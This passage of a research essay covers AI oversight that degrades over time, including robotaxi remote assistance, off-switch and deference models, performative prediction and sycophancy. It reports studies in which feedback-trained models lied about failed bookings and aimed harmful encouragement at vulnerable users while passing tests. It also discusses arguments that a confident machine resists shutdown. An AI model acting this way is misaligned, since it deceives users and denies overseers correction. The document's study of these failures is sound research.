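Outsiders can't work out how large the surge was, because Waymo has not published the number of requests or the waiting times. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies answered a US senator's questions about their remote staff, but none disclosed how often those staff have to help. The case doesn't show whether the cars are safe in normal traffic. At the hearing, Waymo said its cars had 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries in San Francisco than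 human drivers.

### When every request comes at once

The theorems about asking a mentor don't cover this kind of failure. They limit the total number of queries in a run and assume that each answer arrives before the agent has to act. An agent that makes 32,000 queries in a million steps stays within its bound even if it makes them all in one afternoon.

The timing of requests matters. In an invented example, 800 cars each ask for help once an hour on average, and each request takes a worker 30 seconds. On average, fewer than seven workers are busy. If the cars' requests are independent of one another, 20 workers are enough more than 99.999% of the time.

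Then the power fails, and each car needs help after every six minutes of driving. The 20 workers can answer 2,400 requests an hour, so once a queue has formed, each of the 800 cars gets an answer every 20 minutes. It drives for six of those minutes and waits for the other 14. About 560 cars are therefore stopped in the street at any time, even though the cars are following a sensible rule and the workers are answering as fast as before.

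This problem is worse in larger fleets, which also save the most money by staffing for average demand. Independent requests even out as their number grows, so 8,000 cars would need only about 105 workers, not 200, for the same protection in normal times. That would cut the staffing cost by almost half. In a blackout, though, those 105 workers would get to each car only once every 38 minutes, and the car would spend 32 of those minutes waiting.

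Waiting for an answer is also a safe fallback only if few others are waiting. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. Certain cars may therefore need to be freed first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately. A guarantee for a single agent can't account for this, because the harm from one car's pause depends on how many others have paused.

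Waymo's main remedy is to have its cars request human help less often. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo director explains that the company can now alert the whole fleet to a regional outage, so that cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". This should prevent the backlog of requests, but it also removes human checks when conditions are least normal. If the instruction is wrong for some junctions, every car there will make the same mistake.

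The invented pharmacy could face a similar surge. When the care homes join, hundreds of unfamiliar requests arrive in the same week, and the agent correctly refers them all to a pharmacist whose schedule allows for only a few dozen. Either patients wait for their medicine or the pharmacist spends less time on each request.

Preparing cars for one shared shock, such as traffic lights going dark, may not help them with the next, such as a flood. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars, by then in 15 US cities, kept meeting situations they had no instructions for. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company suspended its San Francisco service again in November 2026, after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

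## Changes in users and supervisors

The San Francisco power cut did not change the right way to cross a junction with a dark traffic light. In other cases, the people who decide what is right change their minds or supervise less carefully than before. Deferring to people may not prepare a machine for these changes, because the best-known argument for deference depends on the machine being unsure what people want, and that uncertainty shrinks as it learns.

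### Deferring because of uncertainty

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a single decision. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. It aims to do what is best for the human, but it knows only a probability distribution for U, which may be negative. It has three options:

- It can act at once, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
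- It can announce the action and wait, and the human either allows it or switches the robot off.

A rational human allows the action exactly when U is positive. Waiting therefore keeps the good outcomes and removes the bad ones, so it is never worse than the other options. If U is positive on average, the gain from waiting is the chance that the action is harmful multiplied by the average harm when it is. When U has a normal distribution with a mean of 1, the paper's formula gives these values:

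| Standard deviation of U | Chance that the action is harmful | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 |

The gain is always positive, but the model ignores any loss from asking. Suppose each request reduces utility by 0.001, a thousandth of the action's average value. The robot then stops asking once the standard deviation falls below about 0.41. If the standard deviation starts at 1 and each observation of the human measures U with a standard error of 1, five observations are enough to make the robot stop asking, as long as the mean stays at 1.

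If the human then changes their mind and the action becomes worth −1, a robot whose estimate has a standard deviation of 0.25 still calculates only a 0.003% chance of harm. It therefore acts without asking, and the human has no chance to object.

A designer could have the robot assume that preferences drift. If the variance of its estimate grows by 0.001 with every decision, the standard deviation climbs from 0.25 back to 0.41 in about 100 decisions, and the robot asks again. The wait depends on the assumed rate of drift, which the designer has to guess. Making the robot very unsure from the start is a poor substitute. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

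### Deferring to people who make mistakes

People also make mistakes, especially when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by giving the human a probability of 1/(1 + e^(|U|/β)) of making the wrong choice, where a larger β means a less reliable person. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it follows from their formulas that waiting pays only if

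β < σ²/(2|μ|).

When the mean is 1, the robot defers only to people whose β is below 0.5 if σ is 1, or below about 0.03 if σ is 0.25. A person with a β of 0.1 chooses wrongly about once in 22,000 decisions when the stakes are 1, and 27% of the time when they are 0.1. The less certain robot defers to this person, but the more certain one doesn't, even if asking takes no time or effort. The robot therefore becomes stricter about whom it defers to as it learns and grows more certain, and it may stop deferring to a supervisor whose skills decline.

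A robot is sometimes right not to defer to people. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. But the robot has to judge people's reliability correctly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Ryan Carey showing that a robot with wrong beliefs about people's values or rationality can resist correction even inside this framework. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, if the human is fallible, the robot keeps its off switch only if the robot is uncertain.

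### Fully updated deference

In the model, the robot gets new information about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide for itself.

This possibility is the basis of an objection called fully updated deference. According to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), MIRI raised it against the approach of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The argument runs as follows:

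1. A machine has a list of candidates for what people want, and treats their behaviour as evidence about which is true.
2. It accepts correction because people know something about the answer that it doesn't.
3. It can learn this by observing them. If some uncertainty remains that no evidence could resolve, the machine simply acts on the average of the remaining candidates.
4. After that, a correction contains no new information, so the machine has no reason to obey it.
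5. If the machine can foresee all this, it may already prefer to avoid being switched off, so that it can finish learning and then act.

If the values a machine considers possible don't include people's real values, the machine will be wrong and will also resist correction. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure about the colour, but that uncertainty doesn't help anyone who objects to the paperclips.

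Defenders of the approach reply that the machine fails in the example because the list leaves out people's real values. If the list includes those values and the machine reasons well, it refuses to shut down only when continuing is better for people. They say the danger comes from wrong initial beliefs, or from training that rewards effective action more than accurate beliefs. Critics answer that the reason for wanting an off switch was to protect against wrong initial beliefs. The two sides agree on most of the reasoning, and differ mainly on whether anyone can write a good enough list, or whether the machine's uncertainty will be useful for long enough before it has learned all it can.

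Both sides usually treat what people want as fixed. If it keeps changing, the machine can never finish learning it, and a machine that expects change always has some reason to listen to people. This weakens the objection, but only if the possibilities the machine considers include the right kinds of change. A machine that assumes people's wishes are fixed but their choices are sometimes mistaken can dismiss a change of mind as a mistake.

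*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead presents a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates. The method therefore doesn't require an agent that is already trying to do what people want, and the paper describes building such an agent as a difficult open problem.

### The Oversight Game

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) extend the off-switch game to a series of decisions. They keep a trained agent's policy frozen and add a layer that learns when the agent should ask for help. At each step, this layer chooses whether to act or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust or oversee. Neither sees the other's choice first.

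| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | The agent's action goes ahead | The agent's action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The agent's action goes ahead | The human can replace the action or shut the agent down |

Overman and Bayati deliberately give the human no power to overrule an agent that chooses to act, so that they can study what would lead an agent to defer voluntarily.

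Overman and Bayati's main theorem is that if the agent gains by acting instead of asking in some situation, the human doesn't lose. They assume a Markov potential game, in which each player's expected total reward is the sum of a part both players share and a part that depends only on what the other player does. Suppose the agent stops asking in one situation and its total rises by 3. The human hasn't changed policy, so the whole gain must be in the shared part. The human's total therefore also rises by 3, plus any change in the human's separate part. Overman and Bayati assume that this separate part doesn't fall when the agent stops asking, which they call the ask-burden assumption.

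The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players the same reward, and the theorem is then true by definition. Overman and Bayati reasonably present the conditions as specifications for designers, but the rewards then have to represent the human's interests correctly. They also prove a weaker version in which each player's reward can differ from a common reward by up to κ at every step. The human's loss is then at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 40, nearly as much as the penalty of 50 for entering lava in their first experiment.

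The ask-burden assumption also leaves out a benefit of answering requests when the world changes. At the hypothetical pharmacy, the agent's questions keep the pharmacist in practice and may reveal that a familiar answer is out of date. The model cannot represent this benefit because its rewards, transition rules and list of unsafe actions are fixed.

In the first experiment, a frozen policy trained without lava crosses a grid where the researchers have added some. When overseen, the agent makes a random move that avoids the lava. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, while the players' rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28%. But the players learned when to intervene with the lava already in place. Lava added after they finished learning could be in a place where the agent no longer asks.

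The second experiment used 144 simulated tasks with software tools, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Language models played both the agent and the human. At risky steps, the agent asked 99.4% of the time and the human oversaw 99.8% of the time. At safe steps, those rates were 3.9% and 2.7%. This division of work is efficient as long as the safe steps stay safe. If one became dangerous, it would be corrected only when the agent asked and the human oversaw on the same visit. At the average rates, that would happen about once in 950 visits if the two choices were independent.

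### Standards that rise

People's judgements of a system can change even when the system doesn't. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Voters can prefer one answer, call a tie, or reject both as bad. The votes were cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed.

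For the same pair of models, the share of votes that rejected both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. In 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. If an operator withdraws a system when people reject more than 20% of its answers, it could withdraw one that hasn't gotten any worse.

New voters explain only part of the rise. Among voters the researchers could follow for at least a month, the rise was 1.90 points a month. Voters who arrived later were also stricter from their first recorded vote. The voter identifiers come from network addresses, so they may not always correspond to one person. The data contain no text from the conversations, but the trend remained when the researchers controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts.

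When voters chose a winner, the stronger model's share of the votes showed no trend in 2024. People's choice of the better of two answers is apparently more stable than their judgement of whether either is good enough. This is reassuring about reward models trained on comparisons, but less so about a safety threshold that depends on whether people find an answer acceptable. The shift probably came from the better models people were using at the same time, not from the unchanged models.

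### A change of mind or a slip

Moral judgements are also unstable over much shorter periods. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 participants who completed three to five sessions within two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, including the same six shown twice. Depending on the choice, people departed from their usual answer about 6–20% of the time. They did so more often when each patient had several advantages over the other.

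Some of this looks like gradual change. The researchers fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, and a person's models differed slightly more when the sessions were further apart. Many participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may just have been tired. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow people in the first case but perhaps not in the second, and that the choices alone aren't enough to tell which it was.

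Instability also makes people harder to predict. One type of personal model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 participants who were unstable on both of the study's measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. For three of the four sessions used as a starting point, errors for the unstable group also increased with the number of choices since training. The participants were members of the public making hypothetical choices, so medical professionals might be more consistent.

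If a system rarely asks, this inconsistency makes it even slower to detect a change. One contradictory answer proves a change only if the mentor is perfectly consistent. Suppose instead that the mentor contradicts an earlier answer 10% of the time when nothing has changed and 90% of the time after a change. Each contradiction then multiplies the odds of a change by nine. If the system starts with odds of about 1 to 1,000 that the answer has changed, it takes four contradictions in a row to make a change more likely than not, so the system would need about four informative queries instead of one.

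### Giving recent judgements more weight

Developers who have collected preferences over a long period can give the latest ones more weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) does this in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Its version, NS-DPO, multiplies each comparison's weight by a factor γ for every time step since people made it. With γ = 0.95, a comparison from 20 steps earlier counts for about a third as much as a new one.

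One experiment used comparisons spread over 100 time steps and changed the source of the preferences at step 51, 66 or 81. With a change at step 81, only 20% of the comparisons reflected the new preferences, but NS-DPO gave them about 65% of the total weight. When the change came late and affected most comparisons, NS-DPO predicted the new preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than methods that ignored time. When preferences didn't change, it did as well as ordinary DPO.

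The researchers simulated a gradual change by shifting answers to opinion questions from those typical of the United States to those typical of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO reached over 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for the methods that ignored time. Adding the date to each prompt gave no meaningful improvement.

The experiments simulated all these changes, usually by switching from one reward model to another. In one set of tests, Son and colleagues also chose γ with a formula that included the date of the change, which a real developer wouldn't know. Real data may be harder to handle. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes chat models in commercial use, reward models predicted preferences in later batches of data with only 50–60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Differences in the replies people were comparing may partly explain the low accuracy.

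The guarantee for NS-DPO assumes that the total change in preferences has a known limit and that every time step has a minimum number of comparisons. It therefore doesn't cover cases where oversight tapers off. If developers have stopped collecting comparisons, the method can only give more weight to the latest of the old ones. When people answer inconsistently but their preferences haven't changed, faster forgetting makes the model more sensitive to random slips because it learns from fewer answers.

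### Feedback after the action

An agent that asks only when it is unsure will miss a change in a preference it thinks it knows. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who has switched from Coke to Sprite while the agent's memory still lists Coke. The paper proves that if preferences can change without making the agent unsure, an agent that gets no feedback after acting can make a number of mistakes proportional to the length of the run. If the user corrects the first mistake after each change and the agent updates immediately, the number of mistakes is at most proportional to the number of changes.

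This is a large improvement for little effort, since the user speaks up only when something is wrong. It works for drinks because the user notices a mistake at once and it does no harm. A patient may not notice a dose that is slightly too high, and a correction after a fatal dose comes too late.

People may also need time to judge an answer. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), participants often revised their ratings of a language model's answers after acting on those answers, especially their ratings of accuracy and relevance. Even an honest rating can therefore be wrong about an answer's value, and asking more people for immediate ratings wouldn't reveal this.

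### Approving more and interrupting more

In the theorems, checks become rarer because the system has learned. In practice, people may also relax their supervision because they get used to a product or find approvals tedious. The best large-scale evidence is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Users must approve each of its actions by default, but they can let it run without approval.

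People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 did so in over 40%. Anthropic published these figures in February 2026 and included only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from other users from the start. Anthropic points out that some may also have just changed a default they disliked.

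The longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew. The 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October and January. It rose smoothly instead of jumping when new models came out, which suggests that people's habits changed as well as the models' abilities. Anthropic later reported that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so checking every action would take a lot of work.

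Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving each step, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, approving fewer actions individually may be a better use of attention. At Anthropic, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, so some of the extra trust was probably justified.

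The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same users as not intervening "much more often". The interruption rate alone can't show which reading is right, because it excludes errors users missed. Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those shares also apply to experienced users, they provide context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

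Supervision was also lighter on harder tasks. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude Code partly compensates by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But a confident agent doesn't ask, so this is little protection when its knowledge of the user's wishes is out of date. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, so mistakes are often recoverable.

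### Supervisors who watch less or lose practice

A check protects people only if the person doing it would notice a mistake. Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully because it usually works. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers do several flight-simulation tasks at once while an automated system monitored for engine faults. The volunteers noticed far fewer of the faults the system missed when its reliability was constant than when it alternated between high and low. They monitored well when that was their only task. Busy supervisors may therefore be least prepared for a change after a long period without one.

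Skills may also decline without practice. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so other differences between the two periods may explain part of the drop. If doctors did lose skill, they would be less able to recognise when the AI's answers had gone out of date.

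Lower vigilance delays detection just as fewer checks do. In the tenth year at the invented pharmacy, the pharmacist makes about eight checks a month. If a new dosing rule affects 5% of requests, the pharmacist checks an affected request once every two and a half months on average. If the pharmacist notices only half of the wrong approvals, the average time to catch one doubles to five months, although the record still shows eight checks a month. An agent that learns from the pharmacist may also treat each missed error as confirmation of the old rule.

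## Changes that the system itself causes

A system can change the people who use or oversee it. A pharmacist may lose practice because the system works well enough that it rarely refers cases to them, and viewers may get used to what a recommender shows them. This makes oversight harder, because a fresh human judgement can reveal that a regulator has revised a dosing rule, but if the system has altered the people who judge it, their fresh judgements may just match its output.

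### Retraining on data the model has shaped

Suppose a bank's model rates a loan applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In ordinary machine learning, a model's risk is its average loss on data from one fixed distribution. In the performative setting, the distribution D(θ) depends on the model's parameters θ, and the "performative risk" is the model's average loss on the data that appears once it is in use.

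Operators usually respond to changing data by retraining. In each round they choose the model that would have done best on the data produced under the previous one. For example, if a model predicts a single number θ and outcomes then average a + bθ, the prediction that minimizes squared error on those outcomes is their average. Each retraining therefore replaces θ with a + bθ.

For example, a video service predicts how many hours of clips a viewer wants each day and shows that many. The viewer would want one hour without the service, so a = 1. The value of b is the number of hours that each hour shown adds to what the viewer wants, such as 0.5 or 1.2.

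| Round | Prediction, b = 0.5 | Error | Prediction, b = 1.2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.2 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 0.125 | 3.64 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 1.996 | 0.002 | 20.8 | 5.16 |

With b = 0.5, the predictions settle at a/(1 − b) = 2 hours. With b = 1.2, they grow until they reach 24 hours, the most anyone can watch in a day. With a negative b, they alternate between too high and too low, and if b is below −1, the swings get wider every time.

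Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let ε be the most the data can move per unit of change in the parameters, γ the least curvature of the loss, and β the fastest its gradient can change. If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. For squared error γ equals β, so the condition is that b lies between −1 and 1. If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than a half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. A navigation app that sent all drivers to whichever road was empty would alternate between roads in the same way.

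The theorem allows outcomes to change but still assumes that the way people respond to a model stays the same. Perdomo and colleagues require that the same model, deployed at two different times, produces the same data. If b rises from 0.5 to 0.6 because a friend joins the video service, the settling point moves from 2 hours to 2.5. Their experiment used real credit records but simulated the applicants' responses, so it can't show how strongly real people respond.

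### A stable model need not be a good one

By the tenth round of the video example, the model's error is about seven seconds a day. The viewer now watches two hours a day, twice as much as they would have wanted without the service. The model's accuracy is the same whether or not they are glad about this.

Half of the two hours is a preference that the service created, but an operator who reduces checks as errors fall would conclude that the system has learned what the viewer wants. A query floor wouldn't reveal this, because the viewer would sincerely say "two hours" whenever asked, and regret against the viewer's current answers is zero. With b = 1.2, the errors grow every round and any check would detect them, so a moderate influence on people is harder to notice than a strong one.

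Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model, which is the best one for the data it produces, from an optimal model, which has the lowest performative risk. Their example is a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends on the prediction. In one version, the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ when the model predicts 0.5 + θ. The stable model predicts 75%, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, but the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The optimal model's average squared error is still slightly lower, 0.183 compared with 0.188, because its higher prediction makes heads more likely and the coin therefore easier to predict.

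"Optimal" here refers only to prediction error. If the coin were a person's political opinion, the optimal model would be the one that made the person more extreme. The two models are close together when the influence is weak, but someone has to measure the influence to know that it is. *Performative Prediction* points out that operators tend to retrain in response to any shift, whatever caused it. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) therefore treats detecting self-caused drift in a data stream as a separate problem.

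### Learners that gain by changing their users

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) examine when a learning algorithm will exploit an opportunity like the one in the coin example. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict. Many algorithms never find the second method because they don't account for the later effects of their actions, so the researchers describe the incentive as present but hidden from the learner.

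The researchers built two simple tests of whether the incentive to cause such changes stays hidden. In the first, the learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes perfectly predictable. In the second, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point at the next step, so an agent that cares only about the present should always defect.

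Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners in large populations often failed, although they were maximising the same score as before. The replacement step favoured learners whose earlier actions had made their present task easier. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, also failed without this step. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent set to value only immediate reward cooperated 80–90% of the time.

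Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training reached high accuracy sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Among learners with the same accuracy, the extra change in interests appeared only above 60%.

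The simulation has these effects built in, so it is evidence about learning algorithms rather than about readers. But it shows that an assurance such as "this system looks only one step ahead" can fail after a seemingly harmless change to the training procedure. The proposed remedy rotates learners among separate copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own earlier influence. This nearly eliminated the failures in the simple tests, except in some runs with small populations, but did not work well in the news simulation.

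### Whose judgement should count

If a system can change what people want, its designer has to decide which wants the system should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process so that a person's state of mind can change along with the world, and each state of mind has its own reward function.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob rates being shown them at −100. Once he has seen them he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and rates each further exposure at +100. Over three steps the total is 100, so a system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him. No policy is best by the standards of both Bobs. The paper compares eight objectives that a designer might choose:

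| Whose judgement the system maximises | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Converting Bob pays off after three steps |
| The person at the end | Converting Bob pays off at once |
| The person at the start | Later changes of mind don't count, so a Bob who starts as a conspiracy theorist stays one |
| The person as they would have developed without the system | The system can't help anyone develop further, and may still influence them |
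| The person at each moment, if they develop exactly as they would have without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait pays off, and the system is less capable |
| One version of the person whom the designer considers right | The designer has to choose it, and the system may still push the person away from it |
| Every version of the person, each of whom must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

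The third objective can leave a person in a life he hates, although it sounds safest because the system gains nothing by changing a judgement it has already fixed. Carroll and colleagues show this with a counterexample adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A person called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate it if he became one. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he rates every day of it at −10.

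This objective resembles training on a frozen reward model. Retraining the reward model may not help, because once the system has converted Bob, he will ask for more of the same. Language models are usually trained in a way that is closer to the second objective, since people judge a response after reading it, and the response may have persuaded them to rate it highly.

Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A short horizon rules out slow campaigns to change someone, but it gives the system a reason to show clickbait, because the loss of trust comes after the horizon ends. A long horizon includes that loss, but it also leaves more time to collect reward from a user whose tastes have changed. The paper proves for a simple class of cases that a system that adds up momentary ratings will always cause the change if the horizon is long enough and the average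 reward after the change is higher than the best available without it.

These examples show what can go wrong, but Carroll and colleagues don't estimate how often it would. The examples also depend on "doing nothing" having a clear meaning, which is doubtful for an assistant that someone uses all day. The researchers' more important point is that the mathematics can't distinguish good influence from bad. If Bob's numbers described someone who dreads exercise and comes to love it, many people would want the system to act. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

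### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers train a language model on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, and other language models played the users. In each round, the model held conversations with these simulated users and was then trained on their ratings. There were four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings.

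Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to encourage users who said they were tempted by drugs or violence and who approved of encouragement. It also learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, since they couldn't see the error and gave better ratings.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. A reviewer who read 30 random conversations would have a 55% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

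Two remedies did less than the researchers expected. Mixing in safety data, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but hardly reduced the harm in the therapy conversations. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination.

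The simulated users limit what this experiment can show, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of the four settings is unrealistic. They also chose situations where they expected trouble, and models have changed a great deal since 2024. Still, they established that the training method can produce targeted harm while its own measure of success improves. They also cite a study of real people by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to convince annotators that wrong answers were right.

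On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

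Before release, automated tests showed no problem, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had a test for sycophancy that could confirm this, and OpenAI released the update because the users had responded well. By Sunday the 27th the company had seen enough to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

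OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, so the case doesn't prove that user ratings caused the flattery. But real users did approve of a change that OpenAI soon judged harmful. The company caught the problem within days because the flattery was visible to almost everyone. If the model had flattered only one user in fifty, the same checks might well have missed it. OpenAI has since said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good.

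Sycophancy can also arise without training on ratings. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points on questions that also stated a belief of the user's.

### What sycophancy does to users

A model that agrees with people changes their judgement only if they come to believe it or rely on it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that this can happen even to a perfectly rational user. Suppose an assistant picks examples that fit the user's hypothesis instead of examples that are typical of the world. A user who treats these examples as ordinary evidence becomes more confident without getting any closer to the truth.

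The paper tested this by asking people to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers. With an unmodified GPT model as assistant, participants' confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points over three rounds, a small effect that varied widely between individuals. People who saw random sequences that followed the true rule saw numbers that contradicted their guess, whereas users of a sycophantic assistant never did. If these users were the mentors in a learning system, they would repeat the old mistake with more confidence when the system queried them again.

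*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with a total of 3,075 participants, one of which followed a representative sample of Americans for three weeks. By the end of the three weeks, users of a sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions. Given a choice of response styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, rather than for the quality of its advice. People find out that they are wrong partly through their friends, so this change could remove a check that no developer controls.

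By contrast, *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions in which some users who noticed sycophancy stopped conversing with the AI and used it only for practical tasks. This is healthy for them, but it removes their disapproval from the ratings. The people still rating conversations are then the ones who like the flattery, which is the shift in audience that Krueger and colleagues simulated.

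It is much less certain whether these effects add up to a loop across a whole society. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back, and then learn from the result, until a population settles on something false. In its mathematical model, this is inevitable if people and the AI influence each other and trust is at least moderate. It also found that the variety of ideas in real users' messages to ChatGPT fell suddenly after the release of new GPT versions, and stayed lower. That is consistent with a loop, but a new version can also attract different users or tasks, which would change the messages without changing anyone's beliefs. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes how sycophancy could lead people to share more private information, which would make manipulation easier, but adds that existing studies don't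 establish the complete loop.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The best field test so far found that covert persuasion by a chatbot had very little effect on users' political views. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which it openly tried to change their minds.

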